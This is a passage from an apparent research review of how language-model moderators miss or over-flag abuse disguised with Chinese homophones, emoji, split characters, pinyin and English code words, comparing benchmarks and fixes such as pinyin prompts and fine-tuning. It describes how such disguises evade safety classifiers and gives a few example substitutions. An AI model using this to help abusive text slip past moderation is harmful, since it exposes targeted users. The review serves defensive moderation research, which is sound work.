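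The way the researchers collected the tweets could exaggerate this pattern. They kept only tweets that a classifier scored as probably offensive and GPT-4 then confirmed, which excluded any tweet whose emoji hid the abuse from either model. The study is therefore good evidence that people often use emoji to add to visible abuse, but it can't show how often emoji successfully hide abuse.

It also gives a reason not to flag posts just for containing a particular emoji. For each emoji common in offensive tweets, the researchers drew 1,000 tweets containing it and had GPT-4o label them. For most emoji that show negative feelings, 20% to 30% of the tweets were labeled offensive. A rule that removed every tweet containing one of these emoji would be wrong at least 70% of the time.

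### Moderation services in use

All of these studies test general models with researchers' prompts. Platforms may use other models, add word lists or send doubtful posts to human reviewers, so their miss rates could be higher or lower. In the closest audit of commercial services, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. The posts were in English, and the audit did not test homophones or emoji.

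The services made very different trade-offs between missing hate speech and flagging harmless posts. On a collection of short, explicit posts, Google's service missed 4% of the hate speech but wrongly flagged 77% of the harmless posts. On a collection of mostly implicit hate, Jigsaw's Perspective missed 75% and wrongly flagged 1%. These differences are as large as any that homophones caused in CNTP, so a result for one service is weak evidence about another.

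Hartmann and colleagues also examined 1,086 of the misses by hand. Altered spelling explained 0% to 3% of them, depending on the service, while indirectly expressed hate explained 19% to 28%. The audit included few disguised posts, because one of its two collections consists largely of machine-written statements in ordinary spelling. The low share for altered spelling therefore doesn't show that disguise is a minor problem.

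Kirk and colleagues' test of Perspective covered emoji, but no audit of how a deployed service handles Chinese homophones was found, although one may exist. PCR-ToxiCN provides only limited evidence. RedNote had not removed its comments when Guo and colleagues collected them, since they were still publicly visible, but it is unknown how many similar comments the platform had already blocked or removed.

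## Which step fails: reading, recovering the meaning or judging

To judge a disguised post, a model has to read the characters or emoji, recover the message behind them and decide whether that message is offensive. A moderator's miss rate doesn't show which of these steps failed. For instance, some Chinese users write 人参公鸡 (rénshēn gōngjī, "ginseng rooster") for 人身攻击 ("personal attack"), which sounds the same. When a user complains about a personal attack this way, a model has read the phrase if it can copy out the four characters, recovered the meaning if it identifies the complaint, and judged correctly if it doesn't flag it.

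You can rarely tell from a verdict alone which step failed, and GPT-4o classified some ToxiCloakCN posts correctly for the wrong reasons. Researchers have therefore also asked models to write out the hidden words. Reading should be the easy step for homophones and emoji in ordinary text, because the model receives a common character or a standard symbol. It is less clear whether models fail to recover the message or recover it and then misjudge it.

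### Restoring popular homophones

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models could recover the meaning, without asking them to judge offence. (This is not the group that built the restoration tool tested on ToxiCloakCN.) They collected 365 popular homophones from Weibo and Tieba, such as 鸭梨 (yālí, "pear") for 压力 (yālì, "pressure"), and asked four models for the original word. The table shows the share each model restored.

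| Model | Popular homophone alone | Unfamiliar spellings | Homophone in a sentence | Sentence and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.2% | 2.2% | 5.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 6.5% | 29.3% | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 37.3% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 51.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% |

The unfamiliar spellings are variants of the popular homophones. Some sound exactly like the popular version, so a model that relied only on sound would do equally well on both. When every character was new but the sound was the same, DeepSeek-R1 restored 52%, compared with 83% for the popular versions, and o3-mini restored 34%, compared with 62%. Both models seem to recognize many popular homophones as slang they have seen before. This fits the PCR-ToxiCN result, where models did well on letter replacements that probably included many common abbreviations.

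Some of the drop may come from ambiguity, because an unfamiliar string on its own can match more than one word. Ma and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

They conclude that larger models rely more on reasoning and smaller ones more on memory. But their two larger models are also the two trained to reason before answering, so the study can't separate the effects of size and training. Reasoning can help a great deal even when size stays the same. In the idiom test by Yue and colleagues, Qwen3-8B restored 15% of the idioms when it answered directly and 56% when it reasoned first.

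Putting the homophone in a sentence usually helped, but it also caused new errors. With a sentence, o3-mini restored 62 homophones it had missed without one, and got 25 wrong that it had previously got right.

All four models had more trouble with homophones that are real words, such as "pear", than with strings that mean nothing as written. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar pattern on the coded restaurant and shop reviews. Shortened forms, which put a phrase into fewer characters, were the hardest for every model, and the two small models restored none of them. Exact homophones were not the easiest group for the two larger models, so this study also does not clearly support the idea that near-homophones are harder. Popularity could hide such an effect, since a well-known near-homophone may be easier than an obscure exact one.

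Ma and colleagues sorted the errors into three types but did not count how many fell into each. In the mildest type, the model loses a grammatical particle but keeps the meaning. In another, it drops part of the phrase, as when a model restored a disguised form of "objectifying women" as just "objectifying", which could lead a moderator to overlook who the target was. In the third, it produces a completely wrong word, as when "non-mainstream" became "African drum". All three of their examples came from a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and models restored the same words correctly with the basic prompt. Guo and colleagues found that a similar request made models worse at detecting abuse.

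The prompt pointed out the homophone, which made the task easier than a moderator's. Under the most helpful conditions, with worked examples and sentences from real Weibo posts, DeepSeek-R1 restored 99% and o3-mini 93%. That check covered only ten homophones, but it suggests that strong models can recover popular homophones almost every time when the prompt points them out.

### Knowing a sound and using it

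Recovering the word behind a homophone means working out how the homophone sounds and then finding another word with that sound. Yue and colleagues tested the two parts separately on their idioms.

| Model | Homophone to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Homophone straight to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.6% | 15.2% |
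| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 97.2% | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

GPT-4o could convert homophones to pinyin, and pinyin to idioms, almost perfectly. If it had gone through the pinyin every time, it would have restored about 94% of the idioms (0.996 × 0.946) instead of 62%. Yue and colleagues think it fell short because training text often shows a word beside its pinyin but seldom beside a random homophone. Reasoning models can write down the pinyin as an intermediate step, and their written reasoning shows that they often do.

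The models in CNTP probably did much better on full pinyin than on homophones partly because pinyin gives them the pronunciation, which they would otherwise have to derive before recovering the original words.

Adding pinyin next to a homophone may help less than replacing the homophone with pinyin, as Yue and colleagues did. When Ma and colleagues added it, the scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did not change, and those of the two small models fell slightly. One possible reason is that the misleading characters were still in the prompt.

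Detecting a homophone is also easier for models than recovering the word behind it. Yue and colleagues gave models sentences that each contained a pun and asked for the punning word and the word it stood for. GPT-4o found the punning word in 98% of the sentences and recovered the other word in 71%. For GLM4-9B, a small Chinese model, the figures were 95% and 26%. The models were told that every sentence contained a pun, so the test doesn't show how often they would detect one in an ordinary post.

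Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B evidently has some information about tone that it does not use when it compares two characters. Ji and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a character's tone from the model's internal numbers, and the tone was fairly easy to predict even from the numbers with which the model first represents the character. But when the model had to pick the true homophone over a character that differed only in tone, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

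### Recording all three steps

Wang and colleagues' SinoGlyphBench is the only study here that recorded reading, recovery and judgment together. It tested models on 980 posts with altered character shapes, presented as text or, for models that accept them, as images. For each post, a model had to copy what it saw, write the intended message, explain it briefly and choose one of four labels: an attack on a group, other abuse, harmless, or too unclear to judge without context.

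The researchers compared each model's answer on an altered post with its answer on the original, for 176,916 pairs. The models stayed correct on 75.7% of the pairs where they had judged the original correctly. Misses rose by 6.1 points and false positives by 4.7 points.

The per-label results imply that the models labeled about 50% of the original posts and 45% of the altered ones correctly. The drop is small because out of every 100 verdicts, about 12 went from right to wrong, a quarter of those that had been right, but about 7 went from wrong to right. Many borderline verdicts probably change easily, and running each original twice would show how many change without any disguise.

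Models differed widely in the share of right decisions they kept when the text was altered. The next table gives this share for each model when characters were split into parts, and when similar-looking symbols from other scripts replaced some of those parts. It covers 157 posts given as text, with both the deciding words and the words around them altered.

| Model | Right on originals | Kept, split characters | Kept, symbols from other scripts |
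|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its right decisions when posts were altered, while Intern-S1-Pro, a large open model from China, lost about half. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate on the original posts but kept fewer of its right decisions than Gemini, so a strong result on ordinary posts did not guarantee that a model would cope with altered ones.

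Wang and colleagues labeled each answer on an altered post with the first step that failed. To pass, the copied text had to match the visible post by at least 85%, and the recovered message had to match the original by at least 70%. They also tried looser and stricter thresholds.

| First error | Main limits | Looser limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24.8% | 16.7% | 33.8% |
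| Recovery | 12.0% | 9.6% | 14.6% |
| Judgment | 32.8% | 38.9% | 26.5% |
| None | 30.4% | 34.8% | 25.1% |

Judgment accounts for the largest share of failures under the main limits, but many of those failures probably have nothing to do with disguise. When a model had passed the reading and recovery checks, it chose the right label 48% of the time (30.4 out of 63.2), close to the 50% for undisguised posts. The comparison is rough because these posts may have been easier or harder than average, but it suggests that disguise did little to lower accuracy once a model had recovered the message.

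The labels also make the models' judgment look worse than it was. Mistaking an attack on a group for another kind of abuse counted as an error, although a platform would probably remove the post either way. Annotators also often disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.33 before the researchers reconciled their labels.

The researchers also counted some recovery errors as judgment errors. In a post about words that feminists supposedly like to use, GPT-5.5 left the Chinese word for feminism in its split form, gave no sign of having understood it and called the post harmless. The rest of the sentence matched the original closely enough to pass the recovery check, so the mistake was counted as one of judgment.

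An answer in the reading group can still have the right label. Models chose the right label for 45% of the altered posts, but only 30% of the answers had no error at any step, so about 15% of all answers must have had the right label despite an error in reading or recovery. A model that wrote the restored word when asked to copy the altered one would fail the reading check even though it had understood the post. Wang and colleagues warn that the categories describe outputs and do not identify causes inside the model.

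### The position and amount of disguise

Models in SinoGlyphBench kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only the deciding words changed, 81.6% when only the rest of the post changed, and 68.3% when both did.

Altering the deciding words did more harm than altering the rest of the text, and the number of altered characters does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues compared versions in which the two kinds of change affected almost the same share of the text. Altering the deciding words still lowered accuracy by 2.0 points more, or 1.8 points after they adjusted for the remaining difference in the amount altered.

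Altering both parts reduced accuracy by more than the two separate losses combined. A likely explanation is that a model can often guess an altered word from an intact sentence, but has less context to use when the sentence is altered too. This fits the gains that Ma and colleagues saw when they put homophones in sentences. But altering both parts also changes more characters, which could itself explain the extra loss.

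False positives, by contrast, rose about equally whichever part of the post changed. This looks more like overcorrection, because if models had flagged these harmless posts after misunderstanding a key word, the position of the change should have mattered more.

### What carries over to homophones and emoji

The reading errors in SinoGlyphBench are the least relevant to homophones and emoji. The model receives a split character as several pieces, and part of the test used images, which a model can misread before interpreting them. A homophone in plain text, by contrast, is an ordinary character. Wang and colleagues also say their test does not cover emoji.

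The size of the losses is unlikely to carry over either. Altering a character's shape leaves a visible sign of tampering and keeps parts of the original character. A homophone may share only its sound with the original, and its own meaning can lead the model away from the hidden word. In CNTP, the models missed more homophones than split characters or look-alikes.

The effect of position probably carries over, at least in direction, because any disguise does more harm when it hides the word that makes a post offensive. The risk of overcorrection may carry over too, since Lin and colleagues found many false positives on harmless texts that mix homophones and emoji.

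With homophones, models seem to fail mainly at recovering the meaning. The models in CNTP flagged most of the toxic posts in ordinary writing, so they could usually judge a message that wasn't disguised. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could also identify how the characters sounded, but they often failed to find the intended word. This conclusion combines separate experiments on different words, because nobody seems to have recorded all three steps for posts disguised with homophones or emoji. There is even less evidence for emoji, which the restoration studies in Chinese did not test.

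### English spellings, emoji and code words

For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 in English, each 10 to 15 words long. They disguised every statement in seven ways, including with emoji, and at five rates, from about 10% to 50% of the words, which made 700 versions. Seven models then had to say whether each version was misinformation and, in a separate test, restore its altered words.

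The researchers fitted a curve to the results to estimate each model's threshold, the number of altered words at which it failed on half the statements. A lower threshold means the disguise worked with fewer altered words. "Not reached" means the model still succeeded on more than half the statements with five altered words.

| Disguise | Detection, median of seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, detection | Claude Sonnet 4.5, recovery | GPT-4o, detection | GPT-4o, recovery |
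|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike spelling | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Spelling that forms another word | 4.0 | 3.3 | not reached | 3.7 | not reached |
| Abbreviations | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | not reached |
| Paraphrase | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | not reached | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Code words | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Sound-alike spellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid" did little to hide a statement. Detection declined slightly as the number of altered words grew, but only Qwen3-VL-32B fell clearly below half, at 4.4 words. GPT-4o-mini was borderline at 5.0. Emoji lowered detection more, although Claude and Grok 4.1 Fast still caught most of the statements at the highest rate. Code words, ordinary words with a hidden second meaning, lowered detection the most, and every model fell below half.

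This order is the reverse of the one in CNTP, where sound-based replacements hid more abuse than emoji did. The two studies cover different subjects and languages, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Detection also sometimes succeeded when recovery failed, and vice versa. Claude kept flagging the emoji statements even when it could no longer restore most of the altered words. When the altered spellings formed other words, it could restore the originals at every rate of alteration but stopped detecting most of the misinformation after about three changes.

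Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can flag an unusual pattern without recovering its meaning. Flagging text this way would be overcorrection, which the study can't rule out because it includes no true statements. Models may also have inferred the claim from the remaining plain words. The recovery test required a 95% match with the original words, so a model that read an emoji as a close synonym may have failed despite understanding it.

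The Chinese results better fit the opposite pattern, in which models recover the meaning but fail to detect the offense. Only the recovery test indicated that there was something to restore. A model may be able to decode a word on request but still read it literally when judging the whole sentence.

Missing a code word is less clearly a failure than missing a misspelling. If an unrelated word replaces the subject of a claim, the sentence may no longer contain recognizable misinformation, and a person who does not know the code would miss it too. Fillies and colleagues tested no human readers, so they can't show which versions people would have understood.

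The thresholds are also rough for other reasons. Each curve is based on only 20 statements, which the researchers kept because GPT-4o classified the plain versions correctly. The paper gives two different code-word thresholds for GPT-4o-mini, 2.7 and 3.7. In the recovery results, Mistral and Qwen have thresholds identical to four decimal places for five of the seven disguises. This is so unlikely for two separate models that one set may be a mistake. Increasing the amount of disguise also covered more of the important words, so these curves, unlike SinoGlyphBench, can't separate the effect of amount from the effect of position.

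The numbers should not be applied to abuse. Judging a claim about COVID-19 requires medical knowledge, and the claim is usually spread over a whole sentence. An insult can be a single word, so replacing that word may hide everything offensive in the post. A threshold of four or five words would then be a poor measure of how well a moderator detects abuse.

### Why an alphabet keeps a sound-alike closer to the original

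The different results for sound-alikes in English and Chinese may come from how the two scripts record sound. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the scripts on matching posts.

English letters represent sounds, so a respelling that keeps the sound usually keeps some of the letters. "Kovit" and "Covid" share three of their five letters, in the same places. The disguised word looks like a typing error, and models have seen many of them in training. A Chinese homophone, by contrast, usually reaches the model as an unrelated token. Ji and colleagues note that Chinese in general lacks the regular link between spelling and sound that alphabets have.

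Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, provide some support for the English half of this explanation. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal numbers whether two English words rhymed, using rhymes spelled differently, such as "night" and "kite". When they split the words into single letters, the best accuracy rose from 66% to 79% for GPT-2 and from 80% to 85% for Llama 3.1-8B. Letters therefore give a model usable information about sound, some of which ordinary tokens hide. Yue and colleagues likewise suggest that in languages with regular alphabetic spelling, models may not need to convert a word to its pronunciation first.

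A competing meaning may matter as much as the script. "Kovit" is not a word, so it has no meaning of its own to compete with "Covid". Chinese homophones are always written with real characters, and models had more trouble restoring those that form a real word. Fillies and colleagues found a similar contrast within English. Misspellings that formed another word pushed detection below half within five words for six of the seven models, while misspellings that formed no word did so for only one.

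If that explanation is right, English loses much of its advantage when a sound-alike is made of real words, such as "not see" for "Nazi". This may be one reason GPT-5.4 missed many sound-based replacements in the English posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected.

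## Prompts and training meant to restore detection

GPT-4o can convert homophones to pinyin almost perfectly, yet it often fails to identify the word they stand for. Two studies tried a simple fix, adding the pronunciation to the prompt, and reached opposite conclusions. Other researchers gave models examples of disguised posts, either in the prompt or as training data. Most of these fixes raised detection or overall scores on disguised posts, but some of the gains came from overcorrection.

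### Adding pinyin to the prompt

In the ToxiCloakCN preprint, Xiao and colleagues gave models each post in Chinese characters, pinyin, or both. The table shows macro F1 scores with Chinese prompts.

| Model | Base, characters | Base, both | Base, pinyin only | Homophones, characters | Homophones, both | Homophones, pinyin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.763 | 0.741 | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
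| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.613 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.651 | 0.613 |

Adding pinyin lowered the scores of the three fine-tuned models in the table on homophone posts but raised GPT-4o's by 0.014, although Xiao and colleagues write that it lowered the scores of all models. With English prompts, GPT-4o gained 0.010, LLaMA-3-8B stayed the same and the other two lost less than 0.005. In their conclusion, the researchers write that the method shows some promise but has limited effect.

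The Chinese prompt improved GPT-4o's score on homophone posts but lowered its score on base (undisguised) posts by 0.033. The gap between the two narrowed from 0.069 to 0.022, but about 70% of that change came from the lower score on base posts. On a platform where most posts are undisguised, the prompt would make detection worse overall. The English prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on base posts by only 0.003.

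The fine-tuned models may have gained nothing from pinyin because they were trained on COLD, where most posts are presumably in ordinary writing. Pinyin adds no information to such posts, so training on them would have done little to teach the models to use it.

Giving a model only pinyin nearly removes the difference between its scores on base and homophone posts, because characters that sound the same become the same letters. The three fine-tuned models scored the same on both sets to three decimal places. But pinyin also merges other words that sound alike, so the model has to work out from context which one the writer meant. Mistral-7B's score on base posts fell from 0.691 to 0.613. With Chinese prompts, all four models also scored lower on homophone posts when given only pinyin than when given the misleading characters.

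In some posts, the preprint's program had left the insult in plain characters, so there was little for pinyin to reveal. This test may therefore understate how much pinyin can help.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on real comments from RedNote, giving GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B the characters together with pinyin without tones. GPT-4o missed 125 of the 250 offensive comments, down from 141, while its false positives rose from 6 to 9. Qwen2.5-32B missed 105, down from 119, while its false positives rose from 37 to 39. F1 for the offensive class rose from 0.597 to 0.651 for GPT-4o and from 0.627 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-32B, which brought both models close to the reasoning models' scores.

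Leaving out tones makes a replacement with the wrong tone look the same as the original word, but it would not help when a user has swapped a consonant or written a digit.

Guo and colleagues' standard prompt warned that the text might contain homophones, but their pinyin prompt did not, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pinyin. If the warning improved detection, pinyin helped more than the figures suggest. The gains are also small. GPT-4o made 13 more correct judgments out of 500 and Qwen2.5-32B made 12 more, so a second run could give a noticeably different result.

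The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. GPT-4o improved on disguised posts in both studies, and the models that got worse were fine-tuned models of a kind that Guo and colleagues did not test. Their study also could not have detected a loss in performance on ordinary posts, such as the loss reported in ToxiCloakCN, because every comment in PCR-ToxiCN contains a replacement by sound. Pinyin therefore seems to help large prompted models modestly, and it is probably best reserved for posts that a platform already suspects are disguised.

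### Ten worked examples

Yang and colleagues tried to improve detection on split characters, pinyin initials and emoji, three of CNTP's eight disguises. They left out homophones, which had hidden the most abuse in their main experiment.

Their first method added ten examples of a disguise to the prompt, each with a label and a short explanation. The second fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 samples. In an appendix, they also report the results of prompting the model to restore the disguised words before judging the post. The table gives detection rates for the three disguises and the false positive rate on CNTP's harmless posts.

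| Model and method | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, original prompt | 56% | 42% | 59% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ten examples | 82% | 86% | 79% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | 59% | 51% | 73% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ten examples | 87% | 92% | 88% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, restore first | 97% | 94% | 94% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10 | 98% | 99% | 95% | 30.6% |
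| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 20 | 98% | 99% | 97% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 40 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 31.3% |

Adding ten examples to the prompt more than doubled DeepSeek-V3's detection of offensive content written in pinyin initials and added almost no false positives. However, CNTP's harmless posts are all in ordinary writing, so the test can't measure new false positives on harmless posts in disguised writing.

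### Fine-tuning on ten samples

Fine-tuning raised detection to at least 95% for all three disguises, but GPT-4o-mini then flagged about 825 of the 2,696 harmless posts, up from about 73. If 1 post in 100 were offensive, the model fine-tuned on ten samples would flag about 3,000 harmless posts and fewer than 100 offensive ones in every 10,000 posts, which is too many false positives for a platform to use it.

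These false positives were on undisguised posts, so the model had become more likely to flag posts in general, not just those with odd spelling.

The content of the ten samples could explain this, but Yang and colleagues don't say how many were toxic. They describe the samples only as simple Chinese that GPT-4o-mini had already learned. All of CNTP's disguised posts are toxic. If the ten samples were too, the model could learn to answer "toxic" regardless of the post's content. The experiment would then show the danger of one-sided training data but provide little evidence about fine-tuning in general.

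The training settings also suggest that the model learned to flag more readily without learning how people use emoji or split characters. Yang and colleagues report a batch size of 16 and three passes through the data. Ten samples fit into one batch, so the model was adjusted only about three times, which could be enough to make it flag more often but hardly enough to teach it these disguises.

### Right verdicts from wrong readings

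Yang and colleagues also had native speakers check whether the models understood the disguised text. The paper's misinterpretation rate is the share of answers in which the model misread that text. An answer can count as a misinterpretation even when its verdict is correct.

| Model and method | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, ten examples | 70% | 68% | 47% |
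| GPT-4o-mini, ten examples | 73% | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini, restore first | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 74% | 63% | 43% |

With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 87% of the posts with split characters but misread 73% of those checked. One post says a man looks like a monkey and that it's no wonder people discriminate against him. GPT-4o-mini read "monkey" as "dog" and took part of the word for "discriminate" as an insult for a prostitute. It correctly called the post toxic, but two of the words it relied on were not in the post.

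A high detection rate combined with a high misinterpretation rate suggests overcorrection. The model seems to treat the disguise as evidence of abuse and then guess what the insult is. The same tendency causes false positives. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini flagged a post, written partly in emoji, that admired someone for running five kilometres a day. The writer joked that their own leg would break, and the model called the joke offensive.

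The misinterpretation rates are rough. Most are consistent with samples of only 20 to 30 answers, so one more error would change a rate by three or four percentage points. Yang and colleagues also give no rate for the original prompt, so GPT-4o-mini may have misread just as many posts before it was given examples. In that case, the examples changed its verdicts without helping it interpret the posts.

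A proper check for overcorrection needs harmless posts written in homophones or emoji as well as harmless posts written normally. Some of the normal posts should contain no suspicious words, because about half of GPT-4o's false positives in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) were on comments without offensive terms.

### Restoring the words first

The prompt that restores words before judging tells GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of abuse, then try to recover any disguised words, and finally judge the restored sentence. This worked better than giving the model ten examples on every measure, with higher detection and fewer false positives and misreadings.

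This prompt names the kinds of disguise and instructs the model to undo them, so it is more specific than the request for step-by-step reasoning that made models miss more abuse in PCR-ToxiCN. It also decodes a few common insults as examples. If those insults appear in the test posts, the prompt supplied some of the answers. The low false positive rate again covers only undisguised posts.

A separate program could also restore the words before a moderator sees the post. The tool that Ma and colleagues tested on ToxiCloakCN could do this and needs no training. But it finds far too many false matches when it searches for insults by sound, because it ignores tone and treats sounds that some dialects merge as the same. For example, it matches 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") with 杠精 (gàngjīng), slang for someone who argues for the sake of it.

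The search alone correctly restored 78% of the disguised characters in the ToxiCloakCN posts but wrongly changed 19% of all characters. Checking whether each change made the sentence more probable reduced wrong changes to 0.2% of all characters, but it also reduced correct restorations to 64%. A sound-matching filter therefore depends heavily on context to avoid turning innocent words into insults.

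The tool restored characters much better than a prompted general model did, with an F1 of 0.75 compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o. But it can restore only insults on its list, and it doesn't handle emoji. Ma and colleagues also did not test whether a moderator catches more abuse when given the restored posts, which is what a platform would most need to know.

### Training on thousands of homophone posts

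Wu and colleagues used far more training data than Yang and colleagues, and they disguised harmless posts as well as offensive ones. Their collection, HED-COLD, has 10,000 disguised sentences made from COLD, and 51% of these sentences are offensive.

They chose replacements by looking up each word in Google's Chinese typing software and taking up to three of its suggestions. Most Chinese users type by sound, so the suggestions resemble the replacements people would type. They also used a typing method based on the shape of characters, so not every replacement is a homophone. They rearranged some sentences for variety and removed any whose meaning seemed to have changed too much. People judged that 96% of a sample of the remaining sentences kept their meaning and tone.

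They then trained models on 25,726 ordinary COLD posts and 7,000 disguised ones. The training taught each model to give a disguised sentence the same label as its original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported F1 on disguised posts rose from 0.653 with ordinary COLD training to 0.876 with this training.

These two F1 scores are probably for different classes of post. A model's accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test posts belongs to the scored class. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share is about 40% before the new training and 60% after it, although the test posts should be the same. Most likely, the first score is for offensive posts and the second is for harmless ones. If so, F1 for offensive posts rose to about 0.83. Accuracy is a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on which class is scored.

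| Model | Plain posts, COLD only | Plain posts, with HED-COLD | Disguised posts, COLD only | Disguised posts, with HED-COLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

The extra training seems mainly to have made Qwen2.5-7B a better classifier in general. Before it, the model was less accurate than BERT, a much older and smaller model, even on plain posts. Homophones had lowered its accuracy by only about one point, so solving that problem can't explain most of the improvement. The training raised accuracy by 9 points on plain posts and 14 on disguised ones. When Wu and colleagues left the replacements out of the training data, accuracy on disguised posts still reached 80%.

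BERT and Chinese RoBERTa, a similar classifier, started out stronger and gained only 2 points each on disguised posts, and neither caught more abuse. BERT's detection rate on disguised posts fell from 83.5% to 80.3%, while its precision rose from 72% to 81%. It became more accurate because it wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts, whereas an overcorrecting model would wrongly flag more.

### HED-COLD training tested on ToxiCloakCN

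ToxiCloakCN provides better evidence that the training helps with homophones, because its posts come from a different collection and a different program disguised them. The scores are macro F1.

| Model | Base, COLD only | Base, with HED-COLD | Homophones, COLD only | Homophones, with HED-COLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.647 | 0.566 | 0.658 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.599 | 0.702 |
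| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.547 | 0.718 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.650 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.603 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.624 | 0.725 |

Scores on the base posts barely changed, but scores on the homophone posts rose by 0.07 to 0.17. The two Qwen2.5 models, which both gained about 0.10, provide the most reliable comparison because Wu and colleagues probably copied the older models' COLD-only scores from the original study.

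The training therefore carried over to homophones chosen by another program. It is unclear how well it would carry over to homophones that people invent themselves. Both programs take their replacements from a fixed set of candidates, and the researchers did not test the models on comments like those in PCR-ToxiCN, where most replacements are looser. They also left out ToxiCloakCN's emoji posts.

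### Higher scores on disguised posts

After HED-COLD training, all six models scored higher on ToxiCloakCN's homophone posts than on the base posts. On Wu and colleagues' own test, both Qwen2.5 models were about 3 points more accurate on disguised posts than on plain ones. This is odd because replacing a word with a homophone removes information, so even a model that decoded every homophone perfectly should do only as well as it does on the original posts.

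The models can't have gained this advantage by flagging everything that looks unusual. Both test sets also include disguised harmless posts, and flagging those would have lowered the models' scores.

The models may have learned a narrower shortcut based on which words were disguised. Every offensive post in ToxiCloakCN contains a listed insult, which the program replaces, while some of the harmless posts may contain none. A model could learn that certain replacements tend to appear in offensive posts and use them as a clue, which it wouldn't have when reading the plain version.

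One error that Wu and colleagues report fits this explanation. The sentence, labeled harmless, says that East Asians like youthful faces with baby fat. The model flagged it when the words for "East Asians" and "baby fat" were respelled. The researchers suggest that the model was too sensitive to disguised race-related words. If such errors are common, the training has replaced general overcorrection with overcorrection that mainly affects posts about particular groups.

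Some of the difference could have simpler causes. In ToxiCloakCN, the advantage was 0.014 or less for five of the six models, which might be chance. Wu and colleagues don't state whether they kept the original sentences out of the training data, so the models may have seen the plain form of some sentences in the researchers' own test, though that would not explain the ToxiCloakCN result. Reporting the false positive rate separately for plain and disguised harmless posts would be a good first check for a shortcut.

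### Emoji examples written to fool the model

Kirk and colleagues had earlier trained a hate speech classifier in a way that makes shortcuts harder to learn. They asked ten annotators to use emoji in English sentences that the classifier would mislabel. After other annotators had checked each sentence's label, an annotator changed the emoji or a few words so that the correct label flipped. The researchers then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Three rounds produced HatemojiBuild, a set of 5,912 sentences, half of them hateful.

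In these pairs, the same emoji appears in both hateful and harmless sentences, so a model can't rely on an emoji or the name of a group alone. HED-COLD's pairs instead train a model to keep the same label when the spelling changes.

The starting classifier had caught only 33% of hateful HatemojiCheck cases in which an emoji replaced a group's name. In the first round, it misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' sentences. That share fell by 24 percentage points after one round of retraining, and by only one more after the second.

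| Classifier | F1, emoji sentences | F1, text-only sentences | HatemojiCheck, hateful cases flagged | HatemojiCheck, harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before emoji training | 0.490 | 0.847 | 77% | 20% |
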